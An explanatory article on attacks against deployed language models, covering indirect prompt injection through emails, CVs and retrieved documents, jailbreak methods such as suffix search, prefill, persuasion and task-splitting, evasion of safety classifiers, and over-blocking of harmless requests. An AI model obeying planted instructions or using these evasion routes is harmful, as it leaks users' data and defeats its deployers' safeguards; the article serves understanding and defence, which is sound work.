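# Adversarial attacks and confident falsehoods in deployed language models

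## What a deployed language model reads, writes and can do

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing until it can continue almost any passage, then train it further to follow instructions. Companies use these models to build chatbots, coding tools, and assistants that search the web, read a user's mail or edit documents. These products have two persistent weaknesses. People can write text that makes a model act against its user or the company that deployed it, which researchers call an adversarial attack. Models also occasionally hallucinate, meaning they state false things as fluently and in the same tone as true ones. Both weaknesses do more damage when a product can open private accounts and act in them.

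### Tokens, prediction and training

Before a model can process a message, software cuts the text into tokens: whole words or pieces of words, by the definition in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the document in which the maker of ChatGPT sets out how its models should behave. The model takes the sequence of tokens so far and gives each possible next token a probability. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. A page-long answer takes several hundred rounds of this. If t₁ to tₙ are the tokens already present, the model computes in each round

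P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ),

the probability of each candidate given everything before it. The software usually draws at random from these probabilities, favouring the likelier tokens, so the same question can bring different answers on different runs. The expression has no separate term for who wrote each token, and none for whether a statement is true. A model can pick up a good deal about both from the text itself, but only by inference.

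A model with only this first training may answer a question or continue with more questions like it, since both are plausible continuations. Developers therefore train it again on examples formatted as conversations. In OpenAI's format, every message has a role: system for messages from OpenAI, developer for the company that built the application, user for the person typing, assistant for the model's own output, and tool for whatever a program returned. The application sets these labels, so someone who writes an email cannot relabel it as a user message. OpenAI gives its own fixed rules the most authority, followed by system messages, developer messages and user messages. Tool output and quoted text have no authority by default, and a model should ignore instructions in them unless a higher-ranked source has delegated authority to them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar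 list of parties it calls principals: Anthropic itself, the operators who build on Claude, and the end users.

Training aims to make the model follow the ranking. The model receives the labels as tokens in the same sequence as the rest of the text, and they affect its output only as far as training has taught it to follow them. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its models do not yet fully behave as the document prescribes, partly because no training process can cover every situation that arises in real use.

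### The context window and retrieval

A model's context window is all the text it has available while it writes, including the answer in progress. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares it to working memory. Several current Claude models accept up to one million tokens. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million would be roughly 2,500 pages. Accuracy and recall fall as the text grows longer.

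One morning's mail fits easily in the context window, but a whole mailbox often does not: 50,000 messages of 300 tokens each come to 15 million tokens. Products get around this limit with retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents for passages that match the request and copies them into the window. Retrieval also gives attackers a way to reach the model. As Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for*, an attacker doesn't need access to the product, only a way to place text where the software is likely to pick it up, such as on a web page for a search assistant or in an email for a mail assistant.

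### An assistant summarises the morning's mail

Suppose Dana opens a mail assistant and asks it to summarise the morning's mail. The model's context window then contains the developer's instructions, a description of each tool the assistant may use (search mail, send mail, edit the calendar) and Dana's request. It doesn't contain any mail yet, so the model has to write a tool call to get some.

According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything on its own. It writes a structured request that names a tool and fills in the details, in this case perhaps a search for messages received since midnight. The application's code runs the search and adds the result to the conversation. The model then either requests another tool, and the cycle repeats, or writes its final answer, which the application shows to Dana. By then the window contains text from several sources, and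 the table lists each part with its authority under OpenAI's ranking.

| Text in the context window | Who wrote it | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Standing messages from the model's maker, if any | OpenAI | System |
| Instructions for the mail assistant and its tools | The company that built the assistant | Developer |
| The request for a summary | Dana | User |
| The call that searches the mailbox | The model | None |
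| Four emails | Dana's manager, a client, a newsletter's editor and a stranger | None |
| The summary | The model | None |

Dana wrote one line of this. The emails are probably the longest part, and one is from someone Dana has never heard of.

A tool call is only text until software acts on it, but then it can have effects that can't be undone, such as sending a message. An ordinary application checks that the call names a real tool and that its fields are valid. It has no record of which sentence in the context window led the model to write the call, so it handles a request that came from Dana the same way as one that came from the stranger.

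### Two failures

Suppose the stranger's email contains a polite enquiry followed by instructions for any assistant that processes it to find Dana's messages about a pending bid and forward them to an outside address. If the model follows them, it next writes a second search in the same format as the first. The software runs the search and adds the results to the window. The model then writes a call to send the messages, with the outside address in the recipient field, and the software sends the mail. No component has malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, and Dana may still get a good summary and notice nothing.

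The other failure can happen without an attacker. The client wrote that the two of them should talk about the contract some time this week, but the assistant's summary lists a meeting with the client on Thursday at three, which nobody arranged. Models sometimes add details because they fit the context, for reasons that lie partly in the statistics of training, and the false sentence looks just like the accurate ones around it. Greshake and colleagues noted early on that models make wrong statements in a confident and authoritative tone, and that users may rely on them too much when the answers include citations. Dana could catch the error by opening the client's email, but the summary was meant to make that unnecessary. If the assistant can also edit the calendar, it may send out an invitation to the invented meeting.

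OpenAI lists adversarial attacks and confident falsehoods under separate risks. In an attack, a third party misleads the model into pursuing the wrong objective. A model that gives inaccurate information about a person, for example, has the right objective but makes a mistake in carrying it out.

In computer security, confidentiality means that information reaches only the people entitled to it. Integrity means that information stays accurate and that nobody changes it, or acts on the owner's behalf, without the right to do so. Forwarding the messages breaches confidentiality, and sending mail in Dana's name also damages integrity. The invented meeting damages only integrity. An attack can also produce a falsehood, because a stranger can write text meant to distort the summary. Greshake and colleagues included false summaries of other people's emails in their catalogue of threats. It is hard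 for Dana to tell whether a false sentence comes from an attacker or from the model's own error.

### Who attacks whom

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes a prompt designed to get something the model was trained to refuse, such as instructions for making an illegal drug. The user is attacking safeguards that belong to the model's maker, and any harm falls on the maker or on people outside the conversation.

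In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model will process, and the user is usually the victim. The stranger's email is one example. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the British government's National Cyber Security Centre, gives another. A recruiter's system asks a model to score each candidate's CV, and a candidate hides a line in the CV that orders the model to approve it for interview. Neither the recruiter nor the software that put the CV into the prompt has done anything unusual.

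People confuse the two so often that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) wrote a post to separate them. Some cases fall in between. OpenAI describes a customer who orders a car dealer's chatbot to disregard its instructions and sell a car for one dollar. The user is attacking the developer, and the attack need not break any general rule the model was trained to follow. Many writers call this direct prompt injection. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article on productivity without noticing its last line, which asks the assistant to search the user's mail for social security numbers and forward what it finds. OpenAI wants the model to help with the article, point out the odd request and wait for an answer before acting on it. The pasted line is harder for a model to classify than the stranger's email because the user did not write it, but it arrives inside a message that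 carries the user's authority.

### The lethal trifecta

Developers who take injection for a kind of jailbreak tend to ignore it, Willison (2025) argued in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, because an embarrassing answer looks like the model maker's problem. His essay gives them a way to tell when the problem is theirs. It concerns agents, meaning assistants that take actions in several steps, and it names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal a user's data:

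- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, which is any text or image that an attacker could control;
- the ability to communicate with the outside in a way that could carry data away.

Dana's assistant has all three. The mailbox alone supplies the first two, since it holds private correspondence and anyone who knows the address can add to it. The send tool supplies the third, but removing it may not be enough to keep data from leaving. Willison points out that a web request, an image loaded from an outside server or even a link the user clicks can pass information to whoever runs the server. Designers can easily overlook these routes for exfiltration, which means moving private data to someone not entitled to it.

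The combination can also arise unplanned. Willison was writing partly about the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets users connect tools from different suppliers to one assistant. A user may add a tool that reads private files, then one that fetches web pages, though each is fairly harmless alone. Sometimes one tool is enough. A connector for GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, could read public bug reports that anyone may file, open private code, and publish proposed changes where outsiders could see them.

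Removing any one of the three blocks the theft but does not make the assistant trustworthy. Even with no way to send data out, the assistant could still be led by the stranger's email to delete messages or falsify the summary, and the invented meeting would still appear in the summary. The trifecta is a test only for loss of confidentiality, and it does not show how often a given model will follow a planted instruction, which may be often or very rarely. Willison argues that an attacker can rephrase the instruction without limit, so a developer who has only made attacks less likely to succeed cannot be confident that the protection will hold every time.

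### From image classifiers to office assistants

Research on adversarial attacks of this kind began with image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier mislabel it, and found changes that people could hardly see. They called the altered images adversarial examples, and a fair share of them were also mislabelled by networks with a different design or different training data. Handwritten digits under random noise so heavy that people could barely read them still got the right label about half the time, while digits with the much smaller, deliberate changes never did. Researchers are still working out how general the effect is, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). Attacking a language model often required no such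 search, because the attacker could simply write a sentence. In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that OpenAI's GPT-3 would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated included an instruction to do so, and Willison (2022) named the technique in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in February 2023, just as Microsoft was adding assistants to its Bing search engine, Edge browser and Microsoft 365 office programs. By June 2025 Willison could list more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated data theft of this kind, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. That month, in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, he also described an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that began with an email. Vendors fixed almost all of these vulnerabilities promptly, but usually by blocking the route by which data left, so the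 models remained as likely as before to follow a stranger's instructions.

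## Why safety training can be overridden by crafted prompts

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as help with writing ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. They rely on this training against jailbreaks because blocking the routes by which data leaves an assistant doesn't stop a user who only wants the model's answer. The training works on most requests, but a refusal is a prediction like any other output, and a user can sometimes make a different answer more likely by changing the text in the context window.

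### Searching for text that works

For the image classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues attacked, the search fits in one line. If f(x) is the label for an image x, and δ is the change to the image, the attacker's task is:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) = the wrong label.

A very small δ can be enough because thousands of tiny changes add up when they all push in the same direction. Suppose a classifier sums 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. If an attacker moves every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by 10. If random noise moves every pixel by 0.01, most of the changes cancel and the total typically shifts by about 0.1. Real networks are more complicated than a sum, but this example gives some idea of why a faint deliberate change can do more damage than heavy noise.

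Nobody can change a word by one per cent, so an attacker on a language model has to search among whole tokens. Let x be a harmful request and y₁ to yₘ the tokens of a compliant opening, in which the model agrees to help. The attacker looks for the added text s that makes this opening most likely:

maximise over s: P(y₁, …, yₘ | x, s).

Getting a model to begin its answer by agreeing is often enough to get the rest, because a text that starts by agreeing usually goes on that way. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, found a practical way to search for suffixes that make such an opening likely when added to a request. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, far too many to try. They used the model's gradient, which estimates how replacing one token with another would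 change the probability of the opening, to choose promising swaps, then ran the model on those and kept the best. A suffix optimised on several requests and models at once often worked on other companies' models too. The method got harmful answers to 99 of 100 test requests from Vicuna, a small open model, but the transferred suffixes succeeded only 2.1% of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2.

Those suffixes looked like gibberish, which makes them fairly easy to filter out. Computing a gradient also requires the model's weights, which most leading companies keep private, though anyone can still run the gradient search on a model whose weights are public. An attacker can instead have a second language model rewrite the request in ordinary prose, read the reply and try again. Developers now run large searches of their own. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time to search its GPT-5.6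 model for universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of harmful requests.

### Helpfulness competes with refusal

These searches find prompts that work but don't explain why such prompts exist for a trained model. *Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives two reasons. One is that developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these two goals conflict. For example, a user might ask for an answer in a format that leaves no room for a refusal. Following the format is ordinarily right, and once the model has started, it is unlikely to refuse. As this account predicts, the attack became much weaker when Wei and colleagues replaced an agreeable opening with a neutral greeting.

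Another proposed reason is that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model can understand. A model may have learned to read an unusual encoding from its enormous initial training text, while its safety examples were nearly all in plain language. It can then understand an encoded request without having learned to refuse it. GPT-4, the stronger model, was more vulnerable to some encoded requests than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could not decode them.

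Developers have since closed much of the gap that let disguised requests through. Researchers tested Anthropic's models in 2026 with requests that were encoded, split up or wrapped in a template, and at most 0.2% of attempts succeeded in campaigns of about 50,000. The conflict between helpfulness and refusal has been harder to train away. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026), Anthropic's release report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes failures concentrated in requests presented as a mock-up, fiction or role-play. Fiction is a large part of what people want help with, so a developer can't simply train a model to refuse it.

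A more capable model is also more useful to an attacker once it has been jailbroken. Complicated jailbreaks used to degrade a model's work, a loss that researchers call the jailbreak tax. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss with 28 jailbreaks on five benchmarks. Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance when jailbroken. The much stronger Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning effort, lost 7.7%. Performance fell more on tasks that needed reasoning than on tasks that needed only recall.

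### Refusal in the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that much of what safety training had taught models was how to begin an answer. The paper compared the token probabilities of safety-trained models with those of the same models before that training. On harmful answers, the probabilities differed mostly over the first few tokens. A model without safety training would also continue to refuse if the researchers wrote the start of a refusal for it.

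If safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, an attacker who controls those words can get around it. Some interfaces let a user write the start of the model's answer, called a prefill. When Qi and colleagues supplied five tokens of a harmful answer to Llama 2, a model from Meta, the attack success rate over harmful test requests rose from about zero to about 42%. They then trained the model on answers that start harmful and turn into a refusal partway through, and the rate fell to about 3%. This is good evidence that shallow training was a cause of the weakness. The extra training also made suffix attacks less successful but did not stop them all, so shallow training cannot be the whole explanation.

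Newer models still have some of this weakness. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two versions of one Claude model, the first for general use with extra safeguards and the second for vetted organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair reports that Mythos 5 was somewhat more vulnerable to prefill attacks than the company's other recent models. Starting with a refusal also no longer guarantees a safe answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor, Fable 5.1, describes a reply that declined to name a drug dose for injection and then gave specific details on how to make injecting safer. Anthropic's graders counted many such replies as failures even when they discouraged drug use. The reply began with a refusal and failed only afterwards, which fits competition between helpfulness and refusal better than it fits shallow training.

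### Long prompts and small probabilities

More thorough training might fix both problems. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argued that it cannot fix them completely. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour to which a model still gives some probability. Their proof treats the model's distribution over text, P, as a mixture of an ill-behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

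P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

Training can make the weight α very small, but not zero. A prompt s then acts as evidence about which part is writing. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the ill-behaved part will write the next sentence are

α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s).

If every sentence of the prompt is typical of the ill-behaved part, each one multiplies these odds by about e^β, where β measures how different the two parts are. Reaching odds of R to one therefore takes about

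n = (1/β) × [ln((1 − α)/α) + ln R]

sentences. Suppose α is one in a million and β is 0.5. The attacker needs 37 sentences to make the odds 99 to one. If further training makes α a million times smaller again, the attacker needs 65. Driving the behaviour down by a factor of a million has cost the attacker 28 sentences.

The argument depends mainly on the assumption that the model contains a coherent ill-behaved part, which stays distinguishable from the rest sentence after sentence, whatever text came before. Nobody has shown that this holds for a current commercial model. The argument also requires a probability above zero, but this is a weak condition because nearly every model gives every string of tokens some probability. Finally, the prompt must fit in the context window.

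The theorem gives a prompt length, but an attacker cares more about how hard it is to find the words. The proof picks sentences typical of P₋, but an attacker has no direct access to P₋ and may need very few trials to find such sentences, or a great many. The theorem also doesn't cover a second system that reads the conversation and stops it. It is mainly useful as a warning against expecting training alone to remove a behaviour permanently.

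### Classifiers around the model

Developers have added classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and can block them. For cybersecurity requests to Fable 5, Anthropic uses two stages. A probe, which is a detector that reads the numbers the model computes internally, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to another language model trained as a classifier. The system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests instead. A jailbreak now has to get past both the model's safety training and the classifiers at once.

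Classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones, and a developer can reduce one kind of mistake only by accepting more of the other. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers deliberately block so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. The classifiers should block all requests for things like ransomware, and also high-risk work such as penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its own systems. They block a large fraction of lower-risk requests, such as looking for flaws that other tools can already find. They are supposed to allow debugging and other routine work, but sometimes block it.

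Because nearly all users are honest, even a classifier with a small error rate can block far more legitimate requests than harmful ones. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and a classifier wrongly blocks 1% of the others, it will block about 100 legitimate requests for every harmful one it catches. Anthropic has since loosened some rules. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code, which mostly helps defenders, but not in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to look. The commentator thezvi noted in *Claude Opus 5* that the safety classifiers triggered 5% of the time on one capability benchmark, down from 42%. Published refusal rates can leave out wrongly blocked requests. Fable 5.1 refused none of the benign test requests through the API, the interface for programmers, and 0.34% of them in Anthropic's chat product, but the company ran those tests without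 the production classifiers.

An episode in June 2026 showed that even a minor jailbreak can have serious consequences. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until July 1. Anthropic then found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

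Attackers can also target the classifiers directly. Zhu and colleagues tested Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which they describe as the strongest known method against deployed classifiers. It evaded the classifiers almost every time, and the model kept almost all of its ability. They advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

### What automated attacks still get through

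In the largest recent test of these defences, the attacks were automated and involved no human experts. Researchers began with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in June 2026 and later added Fable 5.1. They compiled 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from cybercrime to misinformation. They tried four families of attack, but ran only two of them in full on all three models. In tree search, an attacking language model writes several versions of a request, reads the replies and refines the promising ones. In persuasion, it rewrites the request once, adding a plausible reason for asking. Five other language models judged every apparent success, and the researchers counted it only if at least four agreed that the answer was harmful.

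| Result | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer after tree search, share of all requests | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Harmful answer after persuasion, share of all requests | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Both attacks combined | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Attempts that drew any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, counting only answered attempts | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
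| Persuasion, counting only answered attempts | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

The newest of the three models did worst overall. Under tree search, Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 almost entirely because it answered less often; when they did answer, the two failed at nearly the same rate. Under persuasion, by contrast, Fable 5.1 failed far more often than Fable 5 even among answered attempts. Failure rates also varied widely by subject. Fable 5.1 produced harmful answers to 45.6% of requests about psychological manipulation, while Opus 4.8 did worst on phishing and ransomware, at 26.7%, where both Fable models were at or near zero. About half of the successful tree searches against the Fable models succeeded at the first refinement step, so these were not the extremely long prompts that Wolf and colleagues' theorem allows for.

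The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Fable 5.1 faced a newer attacking model than the others did, which may have inflated its rates, and people did not check the judges' verdicts on a large scale. When all five judges had to agree, the combined rates fell to 1.4%, 0.8% and 4.1%, and the models' ranking stayed the same. When two votes were enough, Opus 4.8 did slightly worse than Fable 5.1. The count probably also misses some successful attacks, because the judges saw only answers that an earlier automatic check had flagged. In a small sample of the persuasion results against Fable 5.1, about a fifth of the harmful answers opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the harmful content anyway.

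The researchers concluded that even the best-tested models remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure. Anthropic reported in September that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. Both statements can be true because Anthropic's draft severity scale covers only cybersecurity. It rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs and how easy it is to find. A critical jailbreak would score high on all of these. A jailbreak that produced advice on psychological manipulation would not register on the scale. One that found the Log4Shell flaw today would not register either, although the same output would have been serious in December 2021, before scanners could detect the flaw.

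The two sets of results are fairly close in cybersecurity. Under tree search, Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers to 11.4% of cybersecurity requests, compared with 0.6% for Fable 5 and 1.1% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's classifiers may account for part of that gap, though the researchers did not try to model the filters and monitoring of a finished product. Fable 5.1 did worst mostly in categories that its cyber classifiers do not cover.

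Human testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, needed only a few hours with Fable 5's final safeguards to develop a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete long attacks. They were still working on this when the model was released. Three weeks later, Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and that the jailbreaks reported so far were minor. Anthropic had also disputed a jailbreak that a hacker announced soon after the launch, saying it was not a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks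 than GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer unnecessary refusals, but it gives no rates for either, so OpenAI's results are harder to compare.

Some attackers avoid refusals by never making a request that the model should refuse. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce known software exploits. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, however, its testers hid the target and the goal from the model and split the work into pieces that looked defensive or educational, all of which Anthropic's policy allowed. Four of these sessions produced a working exploit, but a weaker model with fewer safeguards supplied the critical steps.

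## Why models obey instructions hidden in the text they read

Safety training teaches a model to refuse requests that are harmful in themselves. It does little to stop the model from obeying a stranger's email that tells it to forward messages, because forwarding messages is ordinary work when the user asks for it. To tell the two requests apart, the model has to consider who is asking.

A model can obey instructions in the text it reads even when there is no attacker. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) simulated an email client with a Microsoft model, Phi-3-medium. They told the model to summarise some emails and never to act on requests in them. In one email, Daniel, who was planning a team-building event, asked the mailbox's owner to confirm receipt. The model sent the confirmation itself.

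### From planted text to a tool call

An indirect prompt injection exploits this confusion. In the attack on Dana's mailbox, a stranger planted an instruction in an email, and the assistant's software fetched the email and joined it to Dana's request in one sequence of tokens. The model predicts its next tokens from the whole sequence. If the planted sentence resembles the instructions the model was trained to follow, the model is more likely to produce output that carries it out. If that output is a tool call, the software runs it.

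Greshake and colleagues first demonstrated this attack against Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion tools and test applications of their own. Bing's sidebar in the Edge browser could read whatever page the user had open, and text on the page that the user couldn't see could influence it. The planted text could be short, since it could direct the model to fetch longer instructions from elsewhere. It didn't always need to spell out a method, because a model given only a goal might come up with its own search queries or ways to persuade the user. The researchers also warned of worms, in which an email assistant copies the planted instructions into the mail it sends, passing them to the next assistant. Their examples were qualitative, so they showed that the attack was possible but not how often it worked.

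### The comparison with SQL injection

Greshake and colleagues likened processing a stranger's text to running a stranger's program. Older software had a similar problem. Many websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. If a site pastes whatever a visitor types in the name field directly into a command, a visitor can change the command by typing a fragment of SQL instead of a name, and may be able to read or alter the whole database.

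Programmers solved this with parameterised queries. The application sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the visitor's text separately as the value for the blank. The database never interprets the value as part of the command, however an attacker phrases it. If someone types a fragment of SQL into the name field, the database searches for that text as a name and finds no match.

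In December 2025 David C argued that language models have no equivalent to the way a database treats commands and values differently. A model only predicts the next token from the text so far. A developer can send an email to the model in its own field, but all the fields end up in the same sequence of tokens. Training a model to give instructions priority, or marking which text is data, can make an attack less likely to work, but in David C's view these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

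David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit the damage a deceived model can do, or not to use one where they can't accept the remaining risk. David C fears a wave of breaches like the one caused by SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them.

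This is a strong argument against expecting a guarantee, but it doesn't show how well a model can learn to tell instructions from data, which researchers have tried to measure.

### How a model tells who is speaking

Special tokens mark where each message begins and ends and which role it has. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked inside four open models to measure how much these markers matter. They wrapped the same passages of web text in the markers for five roles: system, user, tool output, the model's private reasoning and its answer. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the numbers the model computes for each token. Because the passages were the same for every role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers.

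The researchers next took 200 real conversations and put the users' messages inside tool-output markers, much like requests hidden in a web page. If the models relied on the markers, the classifier should have given "user" a probability near zero. Instead, that probability averaged 76% to 88%, depending on the model. The probability of "tool" reached only 9% to 20%, so the markers had some effect, but the style of the text had far more.

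This confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a private file while it summarised a web page. They kept the command the same but varied the text around it, which sometimes included a claim that the user had written the command. Before the model wrote anything, the classifier measured how strongly the command registered as user text. The attack succeeded in 2% of the attempts with the lowest scores and 70% of those with the highest.

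Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist injections mainly by recognising familiar attacks rather than by identifying where text came from. In another test, a standard planted command succeeded at most 2% of the time on all but one of the models. When they added text that imitated a different role, the rate rose to between 56% and 70%. This fits their explanation well. However, they used the classifier only on models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may represent roles differently.

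Position is another misleading cue. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) found that models could appear to have learned to distinguish trusted from untrusted roles while relying on two shortcuts, the type of task and how close the text was to the beginning. Ye and colleagues also found that a model represented tokens less strongly as system text the further they were from the start. Inserting genuine system markers later on did not change this.

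### Measuring the separation

Zverev and colleagues proposed a general measure. Let g(s, d) be the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers when it receives instructions s and data d, and let x be a stray request. The separation score is

sep(g) = E[D(g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d))],

where D measures how different two sets of probabilities are, and E is the average over many examples. The first term has the stray request in the data, and the second has it in the instructions. A model that ignores the boundary gives the same answers in both cases and scores zero.

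Nobody can calculate this score exactly for a real model, so the researchers approximated it by checking outputs for telltale words. In one example, the instructions ask the model to say whether a text about a product launch is positive or negative, and a stray request asks what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the question about crows. The researchers ran each of the 9,160 test items twice, once with the stray request in the instructions and once with it in the data. Among the items where the telltale word appeared when the request was in the instructions, the practical score is the share where it did not appear when the request was in the data.

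They also recorded usefulness, how often the model answered the request when it was in the instructions, as it should. Each cell below gives separation first, then usefulness.

| Model | No special measures | Best prompt wording | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% / 83.3% | 95.3% / 96.6% | Not tested |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 30.8% / 86.0% | 49.8% / 74.0% | 98.4% / 51.6% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 44.3% / 83.3% | 62.6% / 59.7% | 93.3% / 16.5% |
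| Phi-3-mini | 13.3% / 84.8% | 30.8% / 86.2% | 97.0% / 69.2% |

After extra training, models separated instructions from data well, but they also stopped following many instructions they should have followed. GPT-4 did very well with a carefully worded prompt, though it had helped generate the test items and still answered roughly 400 of the stray requests in the text. Without special measures, more capable models often did worse than weaker ones from the same family, perhaps because they could handle both the assigned task and the stray request at once.

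These models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The basic test was also somewhat unfair because it put the data in the user's message, and developers train models to answer users. A model with a high score might still fail against an attacker who chooses the wording carefully.

### Building the separation into the model

Some researchers have tried to help the model distinguish instructions from data without relying on wording. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Normally a word has the same embedding in a user's request as in a stranger's email. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) rotated the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, taking its numbers in pairs and replacing each pair (a, b) with (−b, a). The software applies the rotation according to where the text came from, so an attacker can't write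 anything that removes it.

They then trained the models on ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. Separation scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than for the same models using conventional markers, mostly with little loss of usefulness. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of indirect injections and from 45% to 36% on another.

ASIDE addresses part of David C's argument by giving the model a label that an attacker can't forge. But the model still has to learn what to do with the label, whereas a database doesn't have to learn not to execute a value. The attacks that still worked show that the model learned this imperfectly. ASIDE also needs software that can identify in advance which text is data. That is easy in an email client but much harder in a general chatbot, where a user may paste an article and a request into the same message.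 The models tested had at most 13 billion parameters, and each test was a single exchange.

### Getting planted text in front of the model

A planted instruction can affect the model only once the software copies it into the context window. If a user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the attacker only has to send an email that morning. The attack is harder if the user asks how to claim travel expenses, because the software searches by subject and returns only a few of the best matches.

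Many systems do this by converting the question q and every document D into lists of numbers, E(q) and E(D), that reflect their meaning. They rank the documents by cosine similarity:

sim(q, D) = E(q) · E(D) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(D)‖).

If the software returns five documents, the attacker's must be among the five that score highest. An instruction to steal files has little in common with a question about travel expenses, so it usually ranks far down the list.

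Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested whether a search would retrieve a planted document from 11 public collections of between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents. They used 100 questions per collection and planted one document for each question. The planted document never reached the top five results until they added a short string of tokens tuned to the expected question. With the string added, it reached the top five almost every time in seven collections, and typically more than 80% of the time in two of the hardest. Tuning cost as little as $0.21 per question. The size of the collection made no visible difference, but the attack was harder when many genuine documents closely matched the question.

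The attacker still has to guess what the user will ask. Rewording the question usually reduced success by less than ten percentage points, but tuning the strings on the wrong embedding model could reduce it much more. Strings tuned on one small open model worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's model. The researchers didn't test systems that combine embedding search with keyword search or use a second model to re-sort the results. Either method might stop the attack.

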